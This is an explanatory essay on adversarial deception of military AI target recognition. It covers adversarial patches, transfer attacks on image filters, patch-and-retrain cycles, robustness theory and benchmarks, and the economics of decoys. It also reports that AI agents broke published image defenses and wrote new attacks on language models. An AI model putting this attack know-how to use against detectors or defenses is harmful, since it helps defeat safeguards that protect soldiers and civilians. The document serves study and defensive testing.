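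An attacker may not even need to know which filter the defender uses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, designed an attack on one filter that redraws pictures with a diffusion model, then tried the same altered pictures on eight other filters. These ranged from simple averaging, a method from 1980, to diffusion filters published in 2025. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, although it changed each pixel by no more than 4/255. (This team is unrelated to the Wang behind the side-street tests.)

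Wang and colleagues' explanation is that filters built for the same purpose become sensitive to the same changes. If so, an attacker can use a similar published filter to design attacks on an army's secret one, and switching between filters at random won't help the army much. The result is limited, because the attacker knew the classifier behind the filter, which stayed the same throughout. Attacks designed on a weak filter also transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion filters, so the choice of substitute matters. And the attack altered whole image files, which a truck crew can't do.

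Patterns printed on clothes have also defeated a group of nine defenses. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses.

### Five rounds of patch and repair

All these tests end after the attack, but an army can then retrain its detector and make the enemy start again. Bayer, Becker and colleagues at Fraunhofer IOSB simulated this exchange in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), using the detector YOLOv10 and pictures of people. They computed a patch against the detector, retrained the detector on pictures containing the patch, then computed a new patch against the retrained detector, continuing through five rounds of retraining.

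Plain gray squares lowered the original detector's average precision from 0.59 to 0.52 by covering part of each person, so a detector that ignored the computed pattern would score about 0.52. In the simplest version of the game, where each detector trained on only the newest patch, the computed patterns lowered average precision by another 0.10 on average across all combinations of patch and detector, and by up to 0.16. On clean pictures, the retrained detectors' average precision stayed at 0.58 or 0.59.

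When each round used three new patches and dropped the old ones, a detector retrained for the second round's patches did worse against the first round's patches than its predecessor had. Keeping every earlier patch in the training set solved this. Developers who retrain a detector to recognize trucks painted in swirls should therefore keep pictures of zebra-striped trucks in the training set, because the stripes may otherwise fool the detector again.

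Later detectors did better on average, but none of the training schemes fully restored performance against the newest patches. Nobody knows whether more rounds would produce a detector that no patch can fool or whether the cycle would continue indefinitely. The patches were all digital. Each took about three and a half hours to compute on one high-end graphics card, which is why the team couldn't go much further.

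### What theory can explain

Theorists have proposed several reasons why robustness is hard, each proved under assumptions that may not hold for pictures of trucks.

Robust models may need more training data than ordinary ones. Suppose a picture consists of a million numbers. Each number averages 1 for trucks and -1 for tanks, or the reverse, with random variation of about 20, and the model has to learn which is the case for each number. A rule learned from a single labeled picture is right 99% of the time, but it is always wrong if an attacker can shift every number by 0.25. A rule learned by averaging 25 labeled pictures is right about 98% of the time even under that attack.

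Unlike in the turret example earlier, a model here can be both robust and fully accurate, but finding it takes more pictures. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that no training method can avoid needing these extra pictures in a setting like this one, where the number needed grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of inputs. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) showed that in the same setting, unlabeled pictures, which armies have plenty of, can make up the difference.

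A second line of argument comes from geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, considered data spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. If a model is wrong on a small share μ of the sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in randomized smoothing. With an error rate of 0.1% and a million dimensions, this is 0.003, although two random points are about 1.4 apart. Almost every point then has an error right next to it, however good the model is.

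However, photographs occupy only a tiny, irregular part of the space, because most combinations of pixel values look like static. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated the effect for common image collections and found that geometry allows much more robust models than anyone has built.

The third obstacle is computation. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, constructed tasks in which a robust model exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find it. Training an ordinary accurate model for these tasks is easy, but a broad class of training methods would take impractically long to find the robust one. They invented the tasks for the proof, and nobody has shown that recognizing vehicles is a task of this kind. Checking a trained network is also hard. Katz,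 Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding exactly whether a common type of network can give a forbidden output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

Of these results, the need for more data probably matters most for printed patches. The exact formula doesn't apply to them, because it assumes small changes to every pixel value. But a team with 780 frames of one street still faces a shortage of data, and ordinary adversarial training was unstable on exactly that amount of footage. The geometric argument applies poorly to patches, because it assumes the attacker can change the picture in any direction, while a crew can change only the part of the picture where its truck is. The difficulty of checking networks is also a smaller obstacle, because a patch of limited size can sit in only so many places, so double masking can prove a result with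 a few hundred runs of the model.

No theorem rules out a detector that reliably finds trucks with adversarial patches on their roofs. People usually recognize such a truck, so the parts left visible must contain enough information to identify it.

### Progress on the standard benchmark

RobustBench publicly ranks image models by their accuracy under attack. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 images and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255. Every model faces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 98 models and gives the record as 75.28%, held by MeanSparse, which has a clean accuracy of 93.6%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead puts a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with a score of about 74%. Adversarial training reached 47% in 2018, so accuracy under attack has since risen by less than 30 percentage points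 on images 32 pixels wide.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much robustness could still gain from larger models and more data. They projected that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off near 90%, and that far exceeding their own record by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation. They also showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. At this picture size, some attacks change the image so much that it no longer clearly shows the original object, so a perfect score is the wrong target for this test.

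Newer results fit the forecast so far. The MeanSparse record is less than two points higher, and Bunzel's list, published in July 2026, includes no models from after 2024. That could mean progress has become very hard, or just that researchers have moved on to other problems.

Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean pictures. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right, 5.9 points more than the record holder. On ImageNet, whose larger photographs are closer to what a drone sees, the ten most robust models average 77.9% on clean pictures, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model. The attacker in the ImageNet test can change each pixel by only 4/255. AutoAttack doesn't adapt to each defense, so any model on the list could be less robust than its score suggests.

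### Can AI break defenses on its own?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which Tramèr co-wrote, measures how well AI agents can carry out such attacks. It contains 51 working implementations of published image defenses and 24 simplified ones from the Google course that DARPA had promoted through GARD. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to alter the pictures within a set limit so that the defended model mislabels them. The agent breaks the defense if the model's accuracy falls below half its original level.

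The agents worked in stages. In the first version of the study, the most successful agent on real code got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11 with a full attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

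In the final version, Carlini and colleagues report that several agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones. The models date from mid-2025 and are several generations old, so 37% is better read as a minimum for current AI. Since then, agents have written new attacks, not just applied known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), they wrote attack algorithms for language models, mostly by recombining and tuning earlier ideas, and these outperformed more than 30 existing algorithms.

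Cheap attack research helps both sides, though the enemy first needs the defended model or a good substitute. An army can run such agents against its own detector before fielding it and after every update, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a field exercise. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated attack as the minimum standard for testing any defense.

### What war adds

A benchmark limits what the attacker may do, but a real enemy is not bound by those limits. If a detector withstands every patch on a truck's roof, the crew can also cover the hood, hang a net over the truck or park it among dummies. Adversarial training and robustness certificates both need a defined set of allowed changes, and no army can list every change an enemy might make.

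The army may also not find out that a pattern works. Zebra stripes are easy to notice, but when a less conspicuous pattern hides a truck, the software draws no box and raises no alarm. To discover the failure, somebody has to look at video in which the detector found nothing. If one such frame in 1,000 contains a hidden truck, an analyst would need to check about 3,000 random frames for a 95% chance of seeing one. Meanwhile, an enemy who has recovered a drone's computing module can study the detector at leisure.

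The longer an army takes to update its detector, the longer each new enemy pattern works. Suppose the enemy needs 10 days to produce a new pattern after the old one stops working, and the army needs 20 days to notice the new one, photograph it, retrain the detector, test it and install it across the fleet. The enemy's trucks are then hidden for 20 days out of every 30. If the army needed only 5 days, they would be hidden for 5 days out of every 15.

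### The attacker is short of information too

An enemy at the front has fewer chances to refine an attack than a researcher at a computer, and gets less feedback from each one. Athalye and colleagues adjusted each attack between 100 and 10,000 times, and measured the model's response at every step. A truck crew applies one coat of paint, learns only whether a drone hits the truck, and may be killed before it can try another pattern.

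Even an army with many trucks would learn slowly this way. If drones hit 30% of unpainted trucks on a supply run and 15% of painted ones, commanders would need about 120 runs by each kind of truck for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. During that time the weather, the jamming and the enemy's software would all change. A crew that survives also can't tell whether the paint fooled the detector, the operator chose another target or the radio link failed.

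Few studies examine attackers with so little information. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that successful adaptive attacks have mostly assumed full access to the model, and that attacks limited to sending inputs and observing outputs remain "largely underexplored". *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tests one such attack, in which the attacker sees only the detector's scores and has a limited number of attempts. The attack suppressed detections 77.5% of the time, with patches that typically covered 8.3% of the area. But the attacker made a separate patch for each picture and saw a new score after every attempt, neither of which a truck crew could do.

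Beating a defense in the laboratory can take thousands of attempts, and a truck crew at the front gets only one, so a defense that fails in the laboratory will not necessarily fail in the field. This argument is much weaker once the enemy has a working copy of the detector. The enemy can then make those attempts in a workshop, where a failure does no harm, and put the finished pattern on thousands of trucks, although the pattern still has to survive printing, distance and dust. Laboratory results are therefore most relevant after the enemy has recovered a module from a drone and before the drones' operator has replaced the model on the rest of the fleet.

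## Is it enough to make deception expensive?

Even if its defenses sometimes fail, an army can try to make deception unprofitable. If a thermal camera exposes nine plywood howitzers out of ten, the enemy has to build ten to make the army waste one missile. Strategists call this cost imposition.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, the RAND researchers behind the desert test, write in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that "no system is bulletproof". They draw their argument from the Second World War, when both sides kept finding ways to defeat each other's radio and radar equipment. Success depended on how quickly a side noticed that a device had stopped working, withdrew it and issued a new one. By this standard, a defense succeeds if it forces the enemy to go back to nets and tarpaulins instead of computed patterns, although the nets may still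 hide the truck.

Recent writers mostly make the argument from the deceiver's side. Maurin, the decoy maker, calls a deception profitable if the enemy spends more on engaging the decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and if it gives the deceiver freedom of action. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a paper on computer security, divides the effort an attacker puts into a decoy by what the defender spends maintaining it. An army protecting its target recognition software wants to lower these ratios.

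### Why a higher price may not deter

One objection is that an enemy can copy a successful trick across a whole front. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* reports that Russia used contrasting paint on some of its most important aircraft before it appeared on two makes of heavy truck. Suppose an army spends $1 million designing a pattern and puts it on 10,000 trucks. The design costs $100 per truck, so a defense that doubles the design cost adds only $100 per truck. A defense that forces the enemy to fit every truck with heaters or reflectors adds far more.

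Designing deception is also getting cheaper, since AI agents can already try to break a published image defense for a few dollars. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes a RAND proposal for "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate swarms of autonomous decoys.

Making an attack harder doesn't necessarily make it less damaging, either. Zhang and colleagues attacked a small image classifier that was 73% accurate on unaltered images. With full knowledge of the model, they cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker without the model's design or training data would have to collect and label pictures and build a substitute model, but this attack still cut accuracy to 18%.

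Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) treats deception as a more serious threat than a price comparison would suggest. China's military trains its troops to make enemy AI chase false targets, and the article warns that an unprepared United States could face new vulnerabilities "and even loss". It calls for regular red teaming, stronger models and safe fallbacks.

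### When a decoy pays for itself

On price alone, the deceiver gains when the decoys needed to waste one weapon cost less than the weapon:

$$\frac{D}{p} < W$$

D is the price of a decoy, p is the chance that it draws a weapon, and W is the price of that weapon. If half the decoys draw a weapon, the deceiver needs two decoys to waste one weapon.

The plywood howitzers in the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* cost $500 to $600 each, while the Lancet drones that Russia often uses to attack them cost about $35,000. Reuters' *Czech company sees boom in market for inflatable dummy tanks, HIMARS* gives a price of $10,000 to $100,000 for inflatables that also imitate heat and radar signatures. Weapon prices also vary widely. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) lists a small drone with AI guidance at 18,500 hryvnias, or about $450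 at an exchange rate used in the article. Cherevko (2025), in *Russia orders over 1,200 Iskander-M missiles for 2024-2025*, reports a price of about $2.4 million for one version of the Iskander-M ballistic missile.

The table assumes that a defense halves the decoys' success rate from 50% to 25%. Both rates are invented for the example.

| Decoy | Cost per wasted weapon at 50% | Pays against | Cost per wasted weapon at 25% | Pays against |
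|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood, $550 | $1,100 | Lancet, Iskander | $2,200 | Lancet, Iskander |
| Inflatable, $10,000 | $20,000 | Lancet, Iskander | $40,000 | Iskander |
| Inflatable, $100,000 | $200,000 | Iskander | $400,000 | Iskander |

The defense changes the result only for the cheaper inflatable against the Lancet. To make plywood decoys unprofitable against Lancets, the defense would have to cut their success rate below 1.6%. Against an Iskander, even the most expensive inflatables are profitable if more than about 4% of them draw a missile. Kyiv Post relays a Czech blogger's account of Russia firing an Iskander at an inflatable rocket launcher.

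Even the one result that changed is uncertain, because nobody outside Russia knows exactly what its weapons cost. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* cites estimates from $20,000 to $80,000 for a Shahed drone. If the Lancet's price is equally uncertain, that uncertainty affects the result more than halving the decoy's success rate does.

None of these cases shows that a decoy fooled software. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* says that Lancets carry computing modules for autonomous targeting, but a person may still have chosen the plywood gun as a target.

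### What the prices leave out

In the table, the deceiver uses each decoy only once. In practice, the deceiver can reuse a decoy the next day if it draws no fire, so halving its success rate may make the deceiver wait twice as long instead of buying twice as many. Some decoys even survive hits. One maker told the BBC that soldiers had repaired a single plywood howitzer after at least 14 Lancet strikes. If that is true, the decoy absorbed about $490,000 worth of drones.

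Besides money, decoys take work to set up and maintain. A convincing fake gun position needs wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. At Ukraine's fake Patriot sites, a team stays nearby to move the equipment and tend it after a strike, according to the Modern War Institute. Those soldiers are unavailable for other tasks, and they are close to an object meant to attract fire.

The table's largest omission is the value of the target that the decoy saves. In the table, a $550 plywood gun never pays for itself against a $450 drone. But if the drone would otherwise have had a 10% chance of destroying a $100,000 truck, the decoy saves another $10,000 on average, enough to justify its cost at either success rate. Most of that saving disappears if the drone's owner has plenty more and sends another after the truck.

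*The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* cites an estimate that three decoys for every real asset make the enemy use 70% more munitions and halve the damage. The two figures are roughly consistent. If the enemy fires 1.7 times as many shots and spreads them evenly over four objects, the real one receives 57% fewer than it would without decoys.

Firing at a decoy wastes shells and can also expose the shooter. In a Chinese exercise described by Defense One, one side placed decoy guns and false unit signatures on a range in the Gobi Desert. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting led it to fire at these decoys, which revealed its positions, and it lost more than half of its firing units.

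### Better recognition or cheaper weapons

The same arithmetic shows how much an army should pay for a countermeasure. Suppose 20 of every 100 weapons would meet a decoy, and a new check cuts the decoys' success rate from 50% to 25%. The check saves five weapons in every 100. Counting only those savings, it is worth up to $22.50 on each $450 drone, $1,750 on each Lancet and $120,000 on each Iskander. A software update might cost less than $22.50 per drone, but a thermal camera probably wouldn't. This supports the Atlantic Council's warning that the falling cost of warfare will make new requirements for shielding or hardening difficult to implement.

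An army can also make deception unprofitable by using cheaper weapons. Russia's decoy drones cost less than $10,000 each, while a Patriot PAC-3 interceptor costs over $3 million. CSIS estimates that 48 of these interceptors are produced a month, so 96 decoys that each drew one would use up two months' output. Ukraine developed the Sting interceptor drone, which costs $2,500 according to Maurin. Ukraine can use three Stings on a $10,000 decoy and still spend less than Russia did, even if it doesn't recognize the drone as a decoy. The War Zone's *Cheap Patriot Interceptor Costing Under $1 Million Now Being Sought By Army* reports that the US Army wants a Patriot interceptor for under $1 million, about a fifth of the price of the current version. At close to $1 million, it would still cost about a hundred times as much as a $10,000 decoy.

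### How fast each side adapts

Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix for a new trick takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and retraining people takes weeks. They give no typical time for noticing the trick, because that depends on luck and how often somebody checks the system's output.

In their simulated radar test, reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. But retraining helps only when the sensor records some difference between the decoy and the real target. If the two look identical to the sensor, training the model to reject decoys also trains it to reject real targets.

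The US Navy has cut the time it takes to update the software that finds targets from underwater drones. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a reduction from six months to a few days, demonstrated in an exercise in fall 2023. In *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, the contractor, Domino Data Lab, says retraining fell from 12 months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. This speed also costs money. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) puts the price of continuing the work at $16.5 million. The project looks for sea mines, which are easier to keep up with than trucks because they aren't repainted once they are in the water.

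If deployment starts only after retraining ends, the Navy's cycle takes 12 days. Metinvest, Ukraine's largest steelmaker, needs four days to build a decoy Soviet howitzer, 14 for an American one and up to a month for the most complicated radar, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023). A new design would take longer, since these times cover only construction. The company changes a decoy that has stood too long without drawing an attack. In one case, it added metal to decoy howitzers so that, when heated, they would look like guns that had been firing.

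Outside suppliers adapt as well. Euromaidan Press, citing The Times, reports that Russian surveillance can now tell traditional inflatable decoys from real equipment, and that Britain is sending lifelike flat-pack ones.

The Navy's pace would therefore be fast enough for elaborate radar decoys but not for paint, which crews can change in an afternoon. Retraining for a single paint scheme takes thousands of images of painted vehicles, Humphreys told RFE/RL. Developers could save time by using software to add stripes to existing pictures, but they would still have to learn about each new pattern first.

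### Wasted weapons, missed targets and the wrong victims

A system can waste a weapon on a decoy, miss a real target, or attack civilians or friendly troops. Changing the confidence threshold reduces some of these errors at the expense of others. Suppose a fleet of drones passes 100 enemy trucks, 100 decoys and 1,000 civilian vehicles:

| Threshold | Trucks attacked | Decoys attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
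|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| High | 60 | 20 | 1 |

The higher threshold spares nine civilian vehicles and saves 30 drones, worth $13,500 at $450 each, that would have hit decoys. But it lets 30 more trucks escape. If a truck is worth $100,000, the escaped trucks are worth $3 million, and a commander who counts only equipment will choose the low threshold. An army therefore has to set its limit on civilian harm first, then balance wasted drones against missed trucks within that limit. Moving the threshold can't reduce all three errors at once, though better training or sensors might.

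The harm from missing a target also varies. A truck that escapes today may be found tomorrow, while an armed drone that air defenders dismiss as a decoy can hit an apartment building. ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes a Russian plan to hide a new weapon among decoy drones. A Ukrainian soldier who shoots down drones said that his unit can't tell them apart in the air because the differences are inside the drones. Such defenders have to fire at everything, so cheap interceptors help them more than a cautious classifier would.

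Decoys can also cause misses by overwhelming the analysts who check detections. Arif (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial AI*, points out that relying more on people gives up some of the speed that AI was supposed to provide.

A strike on civilians or friendly troops doesn't fit into the cost exchange, because the army can't undo it and the deceiver doesn't bear the harm. *Make the Adversary Spend More* notes that the same asset can have a different value for each side. A mistaken strike is an extreme case, since the army may lose lives and political support while the enemy gains a propaganda victory. An enemy might then consider a deception worthwhile even if it costs far more than the weapon it misdirects.

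### Where higher costs are enough

Making deception expensive works best as a defense for cheap, plentiful drones that attack vehicles on a road used only by the military. If a drone is fooled, the loss is about $450, another can follow, and developers can update the software between flights. In this case, it is probably enough to detect most decoys and reduce how long each paint scheme works, even if every new trick succeeds for a while.

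Making deception expensive works poorly when the targets are attacked with expensive missiles. Decoys can pay for themselves even if only a few percent of them succeed, so an army needs independent evidence that a target is real before it launches.

A weapon that chooses its own targets near civilians should be judged by how often it makes wrongful strikes when a red team is trying to cause them, not by how much a decoy costs. The army needs to set a limit on such strikes. If the weapon can't meet that limit under red-team testing, a person has to approve its targets or the weapon has to stay out of the area.
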